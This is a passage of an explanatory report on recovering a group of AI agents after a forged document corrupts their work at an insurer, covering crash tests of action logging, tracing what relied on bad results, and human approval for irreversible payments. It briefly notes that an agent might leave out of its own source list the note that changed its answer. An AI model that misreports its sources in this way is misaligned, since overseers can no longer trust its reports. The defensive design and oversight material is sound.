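Xu's experiment shows why giving each action a fixed number is not enough. He interrupted agents' actions at chosen points, for example after a support ticket had changed but before the agent received confirmation. The full system recorded each action in advance, gave it a fixed number and, after a crash, checked the target system to see whether the action had taken effect. It repeated none of 200 actions, while three simpler versions each repeated 117. Without the check, the system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 relevant crashes it couldn't determine whether its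 action had taken effect. An insurer in that position would not pay a claim twice, but it wouldn't know whether the customer had received the money.

The full system handled actions at only about a seventh of the simplest one's rate. When Xu made its evidence log fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. These tests used a single agent runtime on one machine, with a target system that Xu controlled.

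There is much less evidence about recovering whole groups. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required. The guardian agents that Wu and colleagues tested restored ordinary performance in a group of 128 agents by spreading a harmless replacement for one kind of image, rather than by returning the group to a saved state.

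### Finding what relied on a bad result

Restoring everything to Monday would discard four days of mostly sound work. The insurer can save much of it by tracing which results relied on the forged letter. This requires a log of everything each agent read before it produced an output.

Suppose two assessors read the letter, and one wrote a note about the supposed waiver in a shared file of past decisions. Twelve later assessments used that file, and five led to payments. An investigator follows the log forward from the letter to all 14 assessments, removes the letter and the note, and reruns the assessments from the original documents. Some will have the same result, because an agent may have read the note without relying on it. Rerunning them takes less effort than proving that the note had no influence.

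The log must come from the software that delivers the documents, not from the agents' own lists of sources, because an agent might omit the note that changed its answer. Tracing also has to cover trust scores. If the forged letter led the group to an incorrect majority, an honest agent that disagreed may have lost influence for being right, and the insurer should recalculate that agent's score.

*PropGuard* (2026) automates a similar process. It traces harmful content back to the agent where it entered, repairs that agent's memory or tool results, produces a new answer, and replays the later steps. If it picks the wrong source, the replay starts from material that is still corrupt, so the insurer should compare the new results with the original documents before paying anyone.

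### Actions that need approval first

Tracing can identify the five bad payments but can't recover the money, so the insurer should sort actions by whether it can reverse them and decide on safeguards in advance.

| Action | Can the insurer reverse it? | Safeguard beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an assessment | Yes, from a saved state | A complete log |
| Paying a customer or repair firm | Only if the recipient or a bank cooperates | A waiting period, and human approval for large amounts |
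| Refusing a claim | Partly, but the customer may already have cancelled repairs | Human approval for large or unclear claims |
| Sending personal data outside the company | No | Human approval every time |
| Deleting the only copy of a document | No | No agent has permission |

Some effects can be offset but not erased. If the insurer overpays a repair firm, it can deduct the excess from the next invoice, if there is one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes such compensation from controls applied before an action takes place. It describes Cordon, a system that queues outgoing actions and checks them together before releasing any. If the insurer held payments the same way, it might notice 40 small payments to one repair firm that each looked harmless alone.

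Approval works only if the staff have time to read the files. With 1,000 claims a day and ten minutes per file, reviewing 5% of the claims takes a little over eight hours of work, and reviewing 30% takes 50 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest evaluating past cases without time pressure and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.
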